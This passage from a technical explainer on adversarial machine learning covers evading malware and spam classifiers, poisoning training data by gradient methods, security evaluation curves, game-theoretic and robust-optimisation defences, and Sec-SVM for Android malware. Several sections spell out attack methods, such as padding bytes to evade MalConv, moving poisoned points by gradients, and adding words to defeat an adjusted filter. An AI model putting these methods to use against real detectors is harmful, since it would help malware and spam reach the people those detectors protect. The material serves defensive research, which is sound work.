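| Robustness to preprocessing | Which clean-up steps the changes must survive | A tool deletes code that never runs |

The second and third constraints are difficult to check. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so the researchers treat programs as equivalent if they pass the same tests, though the tests may miss a difference. Checking plausibility often requires human judgement.

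The fourth constraint rules out some attacks that earlier papers counted as successes. One of them added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists the permissions the app requests, among other things. The malware still worked, but a simple check for permissions the app never uses would expose the change.

An attacker who wants to add one feature to a program may have to insert a block of code that brings in several others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Some of these may raise the score, so the attacker has to consider the total effect of each block and can't simply add the best features one by one as the spammer does.

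An attacker can deal with this by making a real change to the program, extracting the features again and using the result to choose the next change. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware detectors that moves working code from one app into another. In tests with a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack evaded DREBIN, a linear SVM that examines an app's code without running it, and a version of DREBIN that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Making a modified app took a few minutes on average.

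For Windows programs, Biggio's lecture describes a way to build the constraint into the attack. The attacker makes room in the file for extra bytes that don't affect how the program runs, then optimises only those bytes. A few bytes of padding were enough to evade MalConv, a deep network that reads a program's raw bytes.

### When the set is too small or too large

If the manipulation set is too small, the test leaves out attacks that real attackers can make. Biggio, Fumera and Roli simulated impostors who faked either the face or the fingerprint in a system that checks both. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system normally let in 0.1% of impostors. It let in 10% of those with a perfect copy of the user's face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Many people had believed such a system to be safer than either check alone because they assumed an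 impostor would have to fake both.

Those figures may also show what happens when the set is too large. The researchers simulated fake fingers by replacing the impostor's matching score with one from the genuine user. This assumes a flawless copy, which they acknowledge may be too pessimistic. A designer who took the 70% literally might reject a system that actual fake fingers would rarely fool. Even so, the test shows that the attacker doesn't always have to fake both.

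A set that is too large can also contain inputs that are useless to the attacker. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) notes that changing a single byte can stop a program from running, and that most published attacks still fail to keep the modified files working. Running each file in an isolated environment would reveal the broken ones, but the survey considers this impractical for every sample. Training a detector to resist broken files as well may make it less accurate on ordinary programs, with no benefit, since the broken files don't work.

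With images, too large a budget can change the right answer. If the attacker turns a 3 into a mixture of a 3 and a 7, a model that answers "7" is not clearly wrong.

A norm ball around a malware sample can leave out programs that are easy to make, such as one with hundreds of harmless additions, and include feature lists that no working program has. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for attacking real programs from the start, on the grounds that only a realistic assessment of the threat leads to effective defences. Testing with real programs is slower because the designer has to produce and check actual files.

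### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Poisoning is harder to compute because the damage appears only after someone has trained a model on the attacker's data. Biggio and Roli write this as one problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_c \in \Phi} L(D_{\text{val}}, w^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_c,\, w)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The learner finds the parameters $w^\star$ that minimise its training objective $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean data $D_{\text{tr}}$ together with the poisoned points $D_c$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses $D_c$ to maximise the trained model's loss $L$ on $D_{\text{val}}$, a set of clean examples kept out of training. He uses separate examples because he wants the model to fail on new inputs. If he wants particular errors, he labels these examples with the wrong answers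 he wants and minimises the loss instead.

A made-up filter with one feature shows how the two levels interact. Its training data has legitimate emails with values 1, 2 and 3 and spam emails with values 7, 8 and 9. Training puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, at 5. The attacker adds one email with value $x$, labelled legitimate. The average of the legitimate emails becomes $(6 + x)/4$ and the threshold becomes $4.75 + x/8$, so each increase of 1 in $x$ raises the threshold by 1/8. To get the spam email at 7 past the filter, the attacker needs an $x$ above 18, which the manipulation set may not allow.

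To attack a larger model, he needs the equivalent of that 1/8, which is the rate at which the learned parameters respond to a small change in a poisoned point. There is usually no formula for $w^\star$, but a fully trained model has a useful property. At the minimum of the training objective, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero. If the attacker moves his point $x_c$ slightly, $w^\star$ has to move in such a way that this gradient stays at zero. Solving for the movement gives:

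$$\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x_c} = -\left(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial}{\partial x_c} \nabla_w \mathcal{L}$$

The matrix $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$ holds the second derivatives of the training objective. The attacker combines it with the gradient of the validation loss to find which direction to move his point.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues used a version of this method on SVMs that told pairs of handwritten digits apart. The attack copies an example of one digit, gives it the other digit's label and adds it to the training set. It then retrains the SVM, computes the gradient, moves the point a small step and repeats until the validation error stops rising. One such point among 100 clean examples raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

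That result came from the best of five starting points. In a broader experiment without restarts, the attacker needed to control at least 4% to 6% of the training data to do as much damage. The researchers also let him choose the labels of his points, which they concede he often can't do. For example, a spammer can send any message he likes to a filter that learns from its users, but the users choose the message's label.

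The calculation takes a great deal of computation for deep networks. A network with a million parameters has a matrix of second derivatives with a trillion entries, and the attacker needs a new solution every time he moves a point. Biggio and Roli add that the resulting gradients are unstable. They describe back-gradient poisoning, which takes less computation and avoids the matrix. It traces the training procedure backwards to find how the poisoned point influenced the result. The attacker still has to train the model again after each change, whereas in an evasion attack the model stays fixed.

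### The security evaluation curve

Any single attack budget is partly arbitrary, so designers repeat the attack at many strengths and plot a security evaluation curve of the model's performance against attack strength. The horizontal axis may show the number of changed words, the norm of a perturbation or the share of poisoned training data. At zero, the curve gives the ordinary test result on clean data, and its slope shows how quickly performance falls as the attack strengthens.

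Biggio, Fumera and Roli drew such curves for eight spam filters. They used two linear classifiers, an SVM and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 to arrive. The eight performed so similarly on clean email that a designer could have picked any of them. The researchers then applied the exact attack on linear filters, steadily raising the number of words the attacker could change. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the others at every attack strength. All the spam got through once the attacker could change 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter.

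The curve only broke a tie in that experiment, but it reversed the choice in another, on network intrusion detection. The detector was a one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, which learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Its features were the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in each packet. The designer had to choose between two values of $\gamma$, 0.5 and 0.01.

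Such a detector regularly retrains on recent traffic, so an attacker can poison it. He can take a packet from the intrusion he is planning and shuffle its bytes. The shuffled packet is harmless, so the system has no basis for discarding it, but it has the same byte frequencies as the original. Once the detector has learned to treat those frequencies as normal, he sends the intrusion.

On clean data, $\gamma = 0.5$ did slightly better than $\gamma = 0.01$. By the time about 1% of the training packets were poisoned, it was doing worse, while the performance of $\gamma = 0.01$ hardly changed until more than 30% were poisoned. With a large $\gamma$, similarity fades quickly with distance, so the SVM forms a narrow peak of "normal" around each training packet, including the poisoned ones. A small $\gamma$ gives a smoother function that a few unusual packets barely affect.

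The test used only 205 malicious packets, and the poisoned packets matched them exactly, which is the best case for the attacker. The researchers recommend $\gamma = 0.01$ unless the designer thinks no one could realistically supply more than 1% of the training traffic. The designer can't judge this from the curve, which shows only how much damage an attacker of each strength would do.

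## Training as a game between learner and attacker

Once a designer can compute the worst attack on a spam filter, he can train the next filter to withstand it. The spammer will then respond to the new filter, so the designer has to anticipate that response when choosing the model. Game theory studies such decisions, where each player's best move depends on the other's. In this game, the learner chooses a model and the attacker chooses how to change the data.

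### The first adversary-aware filter

Dalvi and colleagues started from naive Bayes, the standard spam classifier of the time. It estimates how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate email, and treats the words as independent pieces of evidence. With + for spam and − for legitimate email, the score is:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid +)}{P(x_i \mid -)}$$

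Each word adds a fixed amount to the total, so naive Bayes is another linear filter.

The researchers then assigned numbers to what each side gains and loses. The filter gained 1 for a correct decision and lost 1 for letting a spam email through. For blocking a legitimate email, it lost 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment. With a penalty of 10, the filter's best strategy is to block an email only when it is at least 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. With a penalty of 1,000, it must be about 500 times as likely. The spammer gained 20 for each email delivered and, in the simplest version, lost 1 for each word added, so he would add up to 20 words.

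The game has three steps:

1. The designer trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter.
2. For each email that this filter would block, the spammer finds the cheapest changes that get it through. He makes them if they cost less than he would earn, and otherwise sends the email as it is.
3. The designer works out what spam will look like after step 2 and adjusts the filter.

Suppose an email $x'$ arrives that naive Bayes would let through. The adjusted filter considers every spam email $x$ that the spammer would have turned into $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

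$$P_A(x' \mid +) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid +)$$

Here $A(x)$ is the email the spammer sends in place of $x$. The filter uses this sum instead of the original $P(x' \mid +)$. The adjustment can also let through a legitimate email that naive Bayes would have blocked, because a spammer would have disguised such an email before sending it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. With a penalty of 10, the filters missed this much spam:

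| Spammer's method | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | Not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Naive Bayes blocked two legitimate emails in each case, while the adjusted filter blocked at most one. When the spammer added words, the adjusted filter did as well as naive Bayes had done with no attacker.

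These results depend on a spammer who knows both sides' costs and the original naive Bayes filter, but assumes that the designer is unaware of him, so he doesn't respond to the adjusted filter. A white-box attacker would also know the adjusted filter and could get past it.

The weights from Biggio's lecture show how a spammer who can only add words could get past the adjusted filter. The smallest disguise for the email with a score of 6, meaning the one with the fewest added words, is still to add "campus" and "university", which brings the score to −1. The adjusted filter can recognise this as a likely disguise because removing either word puts the score back above zero. So the spammer adds one more word, say "seminar" with a made-up weight of −4, and the score drops to −5. Now removing any single word leaves the score below zero, so the email can't be the smallest disguise of any spam email.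 The adjusted filter therefore judges it as naive Bayes would and lets it through. Dalvi and colleagues didn't test this attack, but it follows from their algorithm.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) made the opposite criticism of the same work. They called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and studied how he might reverse-engineer one. Both criticisms can be right, because Dalvi's spammer has perfect knowledge of a filter, but that filter is no longer in use.

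Most of the 2004 paper concerns a single move by each side, although Biggio and Roli describe its method as repeated retraining on simulated attacks. In one experiment, Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue. In each round the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model. The adjusted filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. The innocent words the spammer added in one round became common in spam and stopped helping him, so he dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and he went back to them.

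### Preparing for the worst deletion

In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain. The learner can then prepare for a white-box attacker by working out the worst attack on each possible model and choosing the model that suffers least:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{x'_i \in \Phi(x_i)} \ell(f_w(x'_i), y_i)$$

The attacker's maximisation is inside the learner's minimisation, so the attacker solves it again for every setting of the weights $w$. Unlike Dalvi's spammer, this attacker always responds to the current model.

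*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) solves a game of this type in which the attacker can delete up to $K$ features from each example by setting them to zero. A spammer does this by misspelling words, and failed camera pixels have the same effect. The attacker does the most damage by deleting the $K$ features that contribute most to the correct answer.

Suppose a spam email has three features, all present, and the filter adds an offset of −1 to their weighted sum. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the score is 4. If the attacker can delete one feature ($K = 1$), deleting the first lowers the score to 1. Three equal weights with the same sum, about 1.67 each, also give a score of 4, but a deletion only lowers it to about 2.33. Even equal weights of 1 would leave a score of 1 after a deletion. Training against this attacker therefore spreads the weight over many features, so the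 filter doesn't depend on any one of them.

Trying every possible deletion during training would take too long. Globerson and Roweis got round this by rewriting the attacker's maximisation as a minimisation. Let $a_j$ be the contribution of feature $j$ to the correct answer. The most that the attacker can remove equals:

$$\min_{z,\,v}\; Kz + \sum_j v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad z + v_j \ge a_j,\;\; v_j \ge 0$$

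In the example, the contributions are 3, 1 and 1. Setting $z = 1$ and $v = (2, 0, 0)$ gives $1 + 2 = 3$, the amount the attacker removes. Since both players' problems are now minimisations, we can solve them together as one quadratic program, a standard type of problem with efficient software. But the program needs an extra variable for every feature of every training example, so in 2006 it was practical only for roughly a thousand examples with a thousand features.

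Globerson and Roweis trained a classifier on 50 images of each handwritten digit, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test image. Its error rose less than that of an ordinary SVM. They also trained on 50 of 4,601 emails from a public collection, and their classifier beat the SVM even when they deleted nothing. On a second collection, from one researcher's mailbox, its advantage disappeared after about 20 deletions, when both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

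The digit experiment deleted pixels at random, a much weaker attack than the one the classifier was trained to resist, so it provides little evidence about how the classifier would perform against a white-box attacker. The argument that the method resists such an attacker depends on the optimisation, which covers only deletion and not, for example, a spammer who adds the word "campus".

### When the attacker has aims of his own

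In a zero-sum game, the attacker wants to harm the spam filter as much as possible. Most spammers want to make money, and they gain nothing when the filter blocks somebody's legitimate email. A designer who prepares for such an attacker may give up accuracy to prevent attacks that nobody has a reason to make.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, therefore give each player a separate cost. With every email weighted equally, and $x'_i$ standing for email $i$ after the sender has changed it, the learner's cost $J_L$ and the sender's cost $J_S$ are:

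$$J_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_L(w \cdot x'_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

$$J_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_S(w \cdot x'_i) + \frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_i \lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert_2^2$$

The game penalizes the learner for wrong answers and large weights. It penalizes the sender for high spam scores and for changing emails, and a larger $\rho_S$ increases the penalty for changes. A single player represents all senders, including honest ones, because they all want low scores. Honest senders hardly need to change their emails. In one version of the game on an email provider's data, the model added 22.5 words to the average spam email and removed 31.2, but changed fewer than two words in the average legitimate one.

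If both players move at the same time, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. At equilibrium, the filter is the best one for the emails the attacker has changed, and those changes are the best ones against that filter.

There may be several equilibria, and this can be dangerous. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but not if each follows a different rule. In the same way, a filter from one equilibrium can do arbitrarily badly against a spammer who plays another. Brückner and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists under these conditions:

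- Both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, and so are the penalties for large weights and for changing emails.
- Each player chooses from a bounded convex set. Words that are either present or absent don't form such a set, so the sender has to be allowed fractions of a word, which makes the filter somewhat too cautious.
- The two losses have the same curvature at every score. The researchers call this a crucial restriction. It holds, for example, if the learner uses the loss from logistic regression and the sender uses its mirror image.
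- The penalties $\rho_L$ and $\rho_S$ are large enough. For logistic regression with equally weighted emails, it is sufficient that $\rho_L \rho_S \ge 1$. If changing an email becomes four times cheaper for the spammer, the designer may need to penalise large weights four times as heavily.
- Either both players attach the same importance to each email, or the cost of changing one email doesn't depend on changes to the others.

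The theorem replaces one that two of the researchers had published in 2009. Kanzow found a flaw in the proof of the earlier theorem. In tests on the provider's data, the algorithm still reached the same equilibrium from different starting points when $\rho_L \rho_S$ was a quarter of the required value. At an eighth or less, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

Brückner and colleagues compared the equilibrium filter with ordinary logistic regression on four email collections. They scored both by the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1. In the table, "changed" emails come from a simulated sender who plays the equilibrium.

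| Collection | Ordinary filter, unchanged emails | Nash filter, unchanged emails | Ordinary filter, changed emails | Nash filter, changed emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' own email | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 (public test set) | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better against the simulated sender in every collection, but worse on unaltered emails. In the provider's collection, it lost more on unaltered emails than it gained against the simulated sender.

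### Who moves first

A Nash equilibrium assumes that the attacker chooses his changes without seeing the filter. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that this fails as soon as he can probe it. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing his own. The learner leads:

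$$w^\star \in \arg\min_w \max_{D' \in R(w)} J_L(w, D') \quad \text{where} \quad R(w) = \arg\min_{D'} J_S(w, D')$$

$D'$ stands for all the changed emails, and $R(w)$ contains the sender's best responses to the weights $w$. If he has several equally good responses, the learner is trained for the one that harms its performance most.

This order of moves expresses the white-box assumption. The designer chooses $w$ knowing that the attacker will learn it before he chooses $D'$. Poisoning reverses the order, because the attacker commits to his data first and the learner then trains on them.

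An attacker who sees the Nash filter before he moves has no reason to revise his plan, since his equilibrium changes are already his best response to it. But by choosing that filter, the learner gives up the benefit of moving first. Another set of weights may provoke a response that does the learner less harm, and he can find it only by working out the attacker's response to each candidate.

The Stackelberg problem has one minimisation inside another, and even the simplest problems of that form, with everything linear, are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. Brückner and Scheffer make it manageable by letting the sender move an email to any point in the feature space. Against a linear filter, his cheapest way to lower a score is then to move straight against the weights:

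$$x'_i = x_i + \tau_i w$$

The sender now chooses a single number $\tau_i$ for each email instead of a new value for every word. Standard software can solve the resulting problem, though it may find only a local optimum. In the simplest version, the sender's loss rises in proportion to the score, and the game reduces to an SVM that requires spam to be further from the boundary than legitimate email.

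To test the filters on real email, Brückner and Scheffer trained them on 400 messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 in each of the same four collections. They then divided each collection's later messages into 20 consecutive periods, giving 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. The Stackelberg filter with logistic losses was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. It was better than the Nash filter in 16 and worse in 14. A zero-sum version, which assumed the most hostile sender, was better than the logistic Stackelberg filter in 9 and worse in 48, so assuming too hostile a sender reduced accuracy on these emails.

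The close result between the Nash and Stackelberg filters doesn't mean that the order of moves is unimportant, because the spammers in these collections wrote their emails between 1999 and 2010 and could not see or respond to the filters in the experiment. The tests show that the modelled sender's changes resemble the way spam changes over the years. Consistent with this, the game-based filters gained little on the TREC collection, which covers only about three months.

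### Choosing a filter at random

A learner who moves first with a single model gives the attacker a fixed target. Suppose an email service has two filters with different weaknesses, and that the spammer has room for only one trick in each email:

| | Misspelt words | Added innocent words |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | Delivered | Blocked |
| Filter B | Blocked | Delivered |

If the service uses filter A and the spammer knows it, he misspells his words and all his spam gets through. If the service switches to B, he starts adding innocent words, and the two sides keep switching in a cycle, much as in Dalvi's repeated game. But if the service tosses a coin to choose the filter for each email after it arrives, it blocks half the spam whichever trick he uses. This kind of random choice is called a mixed strategy. The spammer can't do better than half even if he has full copies of both filters and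 knows the coin is fair, because the only thing he doesn't know is the result of the toss.

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that, in a zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the order of moves doesn't matter if both players can randomise. The player who goes second may see the other's probabilities but not the move drawn from them. In the example the result is one half, whoever goes first. A learner that can adjust a filter's weights continuously has infinitely many moves, so the theorem doesn't apply without further conditions.

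For a mixture that uses model $f_j$ with probability $p_j$, the attacker's best chance of causing an error on input $x$, whose correct label is $y$, is:

$$\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} \sum_j p_j \, \mathbf{1}[f_j(x') \ne y]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if model $f_j$ gets the changed input wrong and 0 if it doesn't. If some permitted change fools every model, the sum reaches 1 and the mixture gives no protection. A spammer who can use both tricks at once might well find such a change. One will often exist for models trained on similar data, because they share many errors. Mixing helps when the models have different weaknesses and no single change exploits them all. If one model is already secure, adding weaker ones does harm, because the attacker has a chance whenever a weaker one is drawn.

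Even when choosing a filter at random helps, a fixed combination of filters may do better. Suppose three spam filters are each fooled by a different trick, and the spammer can use only one trick per email. Choosing a filter at random lets a third of the spam through, whereas a majority vote blocks all of it. The vote works only with three or more filters, because two can tie.

Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If each email has a 50% chance of delivery, a spammer who sends ten copies to the same person gets at least one through 99.9% of the time. Randomised smoothing instead uses randomness to obtain a certificate. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer.

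### Unknown motives and heavy computation

Biggio and Roli doubt that these games describe real attackers. They write that adversarial learning isn't a board game with well-defined rules, and that a real attacker's aims may differ from those in the model. Brückner and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried to estimate $\rho_S$, the sender's cost of changing an email. They set aside the more recent training emails to estimate it, but $\rho_S$ made almost no difference on those emails, although it mattered on later ones. They concluded that $\rho_S$ is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of future attacks.

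The harm from misjudging the attacker's motives depends on the game. A zero-sum solution limits the damage from any attacker who stays within the manipulation set, whatever he wants, so a wrong guess only makes the filter too cautious. A Nash or Stackelberg filter gains accuracy by assuming a particular motive, so an attacker with a different one may do more damage than the designer planned for.

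A designer who is unsure which type of attacker he faces can use a Bayesian game, in which he assigns a probability to each type and minimises his average loss. The table of F-measures can be used for a simple version with two types, a sender who changes nothing and one who plays the equilibrium. On the provider's emails, the Nash filter loses 0.033 against the first type and gains 0.013 against the second, so it has the higher average only if the second type is more than about 72% likely. On the mailing lists it loses 0.003 and gains 0.018, so the second type need only be more than about 14% likely. The designer still has to estimate those probabilities. Biggio and Roli suggest watching how real attackers behave after deployment and correcting the model, which brings part of the reactive approach back into security by design.

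The other main objection is the amount of computation required. Dalvi and colleagues calculated that the number of possible classifiers is doubly exponential in the number of features. With five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible emails and over four billion ways to label them as spam or legitimate. Gradient-based methods avoid listing every classifier, but training the Nash filters still took up to 150 times as long as training the ordinary ones. The benefit also shrank as the researchers added training emails, even though larger training sets require more computation.

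The uniqueness theorem also applies only to models that are linear in their weights, which excludes deep networks. For linear models, some games take much less computation to solve than these timings suggest, because the attacker's best move has a closed-form solution that the designer can put directly into the training objective.

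## Robust optimisation and its link to regularisation

The zero-sum game of Globerson and Roweis belongs to robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for the decision with the best worst case over a stated set of disturbances. When the manipulation set is a norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each example, the designer minimises the worst-case loss, the highest loss the attacker can cause with his changes $\delta_i$:

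$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell(f_w(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

If the model is linear, the designer can solve the inner maximisation exactly and replace it with a term that depends only on the size of the weights.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier gives an input the score $w \cdot x + b$, and that the label $y$ is +1 for malicious inputs and −1 for harmless ones. The margin is $y(w \cdot x + b)$. It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. After the attacker adds $\delta$, the margin becomes:

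$$y(w \cdot (x + \delta) + b) = y(w \cdot x + b) + y\,(w \cdot \delta)$$

The attacker can only affect the last term, so he makes it as negative as his budget allows. His best choice depends on the norm:

- Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, he can change every feature by $\epsilon$. He shifts each one in the harmful direction, and the margin falls by $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots)$, which is $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights.
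- Under an $\ell_1$ budget, he has a total of $\epsilon$ to divide among the features. He spends it all on the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times that weight, which is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the weights.
- Under an $\ell_2$ budget, he moves the input in line with the weights, and the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times their $\ell_2$ norm.

In general, the margin falls by at most $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$, where $\lVert w \rVert_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, the largest value of $w \cdot \delta$ over all $\delta$ with a norm of at most 1. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are each other's duals, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual.

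For example, take weights $(2, -1)$, no offset, and a malicious input $(1, 0)$. The margin is 2. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the worst attacks are:

| Norm of the change | Worst change | Dual norm of the weights | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $(-0.5, +0.5)$ | 3 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | $(-0.45, +0.22)$ | 2.24 | 0.88 |
| $\ell_1$ | $(-0.5, 0)$ | 2 | 1 |

The attacker may do less damage than this if the features have a limited range. For instance, he can't lower a word count that is already zero.

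The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the smallest margin gives the largest loss. If $h$ is the loss as a function of the margin, the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation:

$$\min_{w,b} \sum_i h\big(y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_*\big)$$

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues use this form in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024). They point out that the problem is convex, so a training algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. For classification, they replace the norm with one extra variable, where Globerson and Roweis needed many more.

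General-purpose software can still be slow on problems of this type. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to predict a trait of 504 lines of wheat from whole genomes. Their algorithm took less than five minutes, while a standard solver had not finished after a day.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective, usually to stop the model from fitting noise in its training data. An $\ell_2$ penalty shrinks all the weights, while an $\ell_1$ penalty sets many of them to exactly zero, so the model uses few features. The derivation above gives a second reason to penalise large weights, and it suggests using the dual of the norm that limits the attacker.

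An attacker who slightly changes every pixel of an image gains from every weight, so the designer should keep the sum of the absolute weights small. A spammer who changes a few words gains mainly from the largest weights, so the designer should limit those. Weights of $(3, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$ have the same $\ell_1$ penalty because their sums are equal. The $\ell_\infty$ penalty is lower for the second set, which loses less when the spammer deletes a feature, as in Globerson and Roweis's game.

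*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) examines this choice mathematically for linear classifiers trained against worst-case changes with a separate penalty on their weights. When there are many features and many examples, the best penalty is often the dual norm, and the choice matters more as the attacker's budget grows. The paper also finds that the best penalty can shift smoothly from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_1$ as the attack gets stronger, so the dual norm is not always best against a weak attacker.

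### When worst-case training gives an ordinary SVM

The standard SVM minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, plus a penalty on the squared $\ell_2$ norm of its weights. The hinge loss is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that an SVM of this kind also solves a worst-case problem.

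In their theorem, the attacker has one budget $c$ for the whole training set and can divide it among the examples as he likes. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then for every choice of $w$ and $b$:

$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le c} \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i) + b)\big) = c\lVert w \rVert_* + \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

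The left side is the worst-case loss, and the right side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty. Since they are equal for every classifier, minimising either one gives the same result. With the $\ell_2$ norm, the right side is the SVM objective, except that the standard SVM squares the norm. Xu and colleagues show that the squaring makes no difference once the designer adjusts the constant in front of the penalty.

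The proof has two parts. First, the hinge loss rises by at most 1 when the margin falls by 1, so the attacker can add no more than $c\lVert w \rVert_*$ to the total loss, however he divides his budget. Second, he can always reach that limit by using his whole budget on one misclassified example. Every classifier gets at least one training example wrong, and any further fall in that example's margin raises the loss by the same amount.

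The second part fails if a classifier gets every example right. Suppose the training set contains only the input $(1, 0)$ from the earlier example, whose margin is 2. An $\ell_1$ budget of 0.5 lowers the margin to 1, so the hinge loss is still zero, but the penalty is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The penalty is then only an upper bound on the damage. The same applies to SVMs with an RBF kernel, because the kernel's transformation always makes the training data separable. Moreover, the kernel version of the theorem limits changes to the transformed data, but the attacker changes the original inputs.

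The shared budget is an important condition. The min-max problem at the start of this section gives each example a separate budget. Take three emails with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1, and suppose that a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker lower a margin by 1:

| Margin before the attack | Hinge loss, no attack | Hinge loss, one shared budget | Hinge loss, separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
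| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

With a shared budget, the attacker adds exactly 1 to the total loss, which equals the penalty. With separate budgets he adds 2, because two of the three emails have margins low enough for the attack to raise their loss. When budgets are separate, the dual norm stays inside each example's loss, and an example well on the correct side has no effect on the weights. When the budget is shared, the norm moves outside the sum, and training favours smaller weights whatever the examples are.

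Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too cautious, because they allow the worst disturbance to every example at once. That objection is fair for random noise but weaker for evasion, since a spammer who disguises one email can disguise the next just as thoroughly.

They also suggest choosing the penalty from data. The designer splits the training set in half, treats one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and measures the size and direction of the disturbance. This captures natural variation, but an attacker may change features that hardly vary in ordinary data, so the designer still needs a threat model.

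### Limiting the weights of an Android malware detector

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to DREBIN, a linear SVM that detects Android malware. DREBIN's features are text strings found in an app, such as permissions and calls to system functions, and each feature is 1 if the string is present and 0 otherwise. Every change may break the app or leave traces, so malware authors want to change as few features as possible. The attack is therefore sparse, and the matching penalty is the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

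If the attacker changes $K$ features, the score falls by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights, which is at most $K$ times the largest. Suppose an app scores 2.2. One change may be enough to evade the detector if the largest absolute weight is 2.5, but the attacker needs at least five changes if it is no more than 0.5.

Dividing every weight by five would not help, since the scores would shrink by the same factor. The hinge loss penalises any margin below 1, so training has to spread the weight over many features to keep the margins large with small weights.

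The researchers' method, Sec-SVM, minimises the usual SVM objective but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound. After each training step, the algorithm moves any weight outside the bounds to the nearer bound. The researchers chose the bounds by simulating white-box attacks on held-out data, and scored each setting by its detection rate without an attack plus one hundredth of its average detection rate under attack. The small factor kept them from giving up much performance without an attack in exchange for security.

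The dataset contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. Each of the ten runs used 30,000 apps for training and the 10,000 most informative of over a million features. The experiments compared Sec-SVM with the original SVM and with an ensemble that averages 50 SVMs, each trained on a random part of the data and features. Averaging also evens out the weights, but less systematically than Sec-SVM does.

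The white-box attacker used the exact attack on linear classifiers. He could add any feature, and in a second version of the test he could also remove features from the app's code. He could not remove anything from the manifest, because the app needs the permissions listed there.

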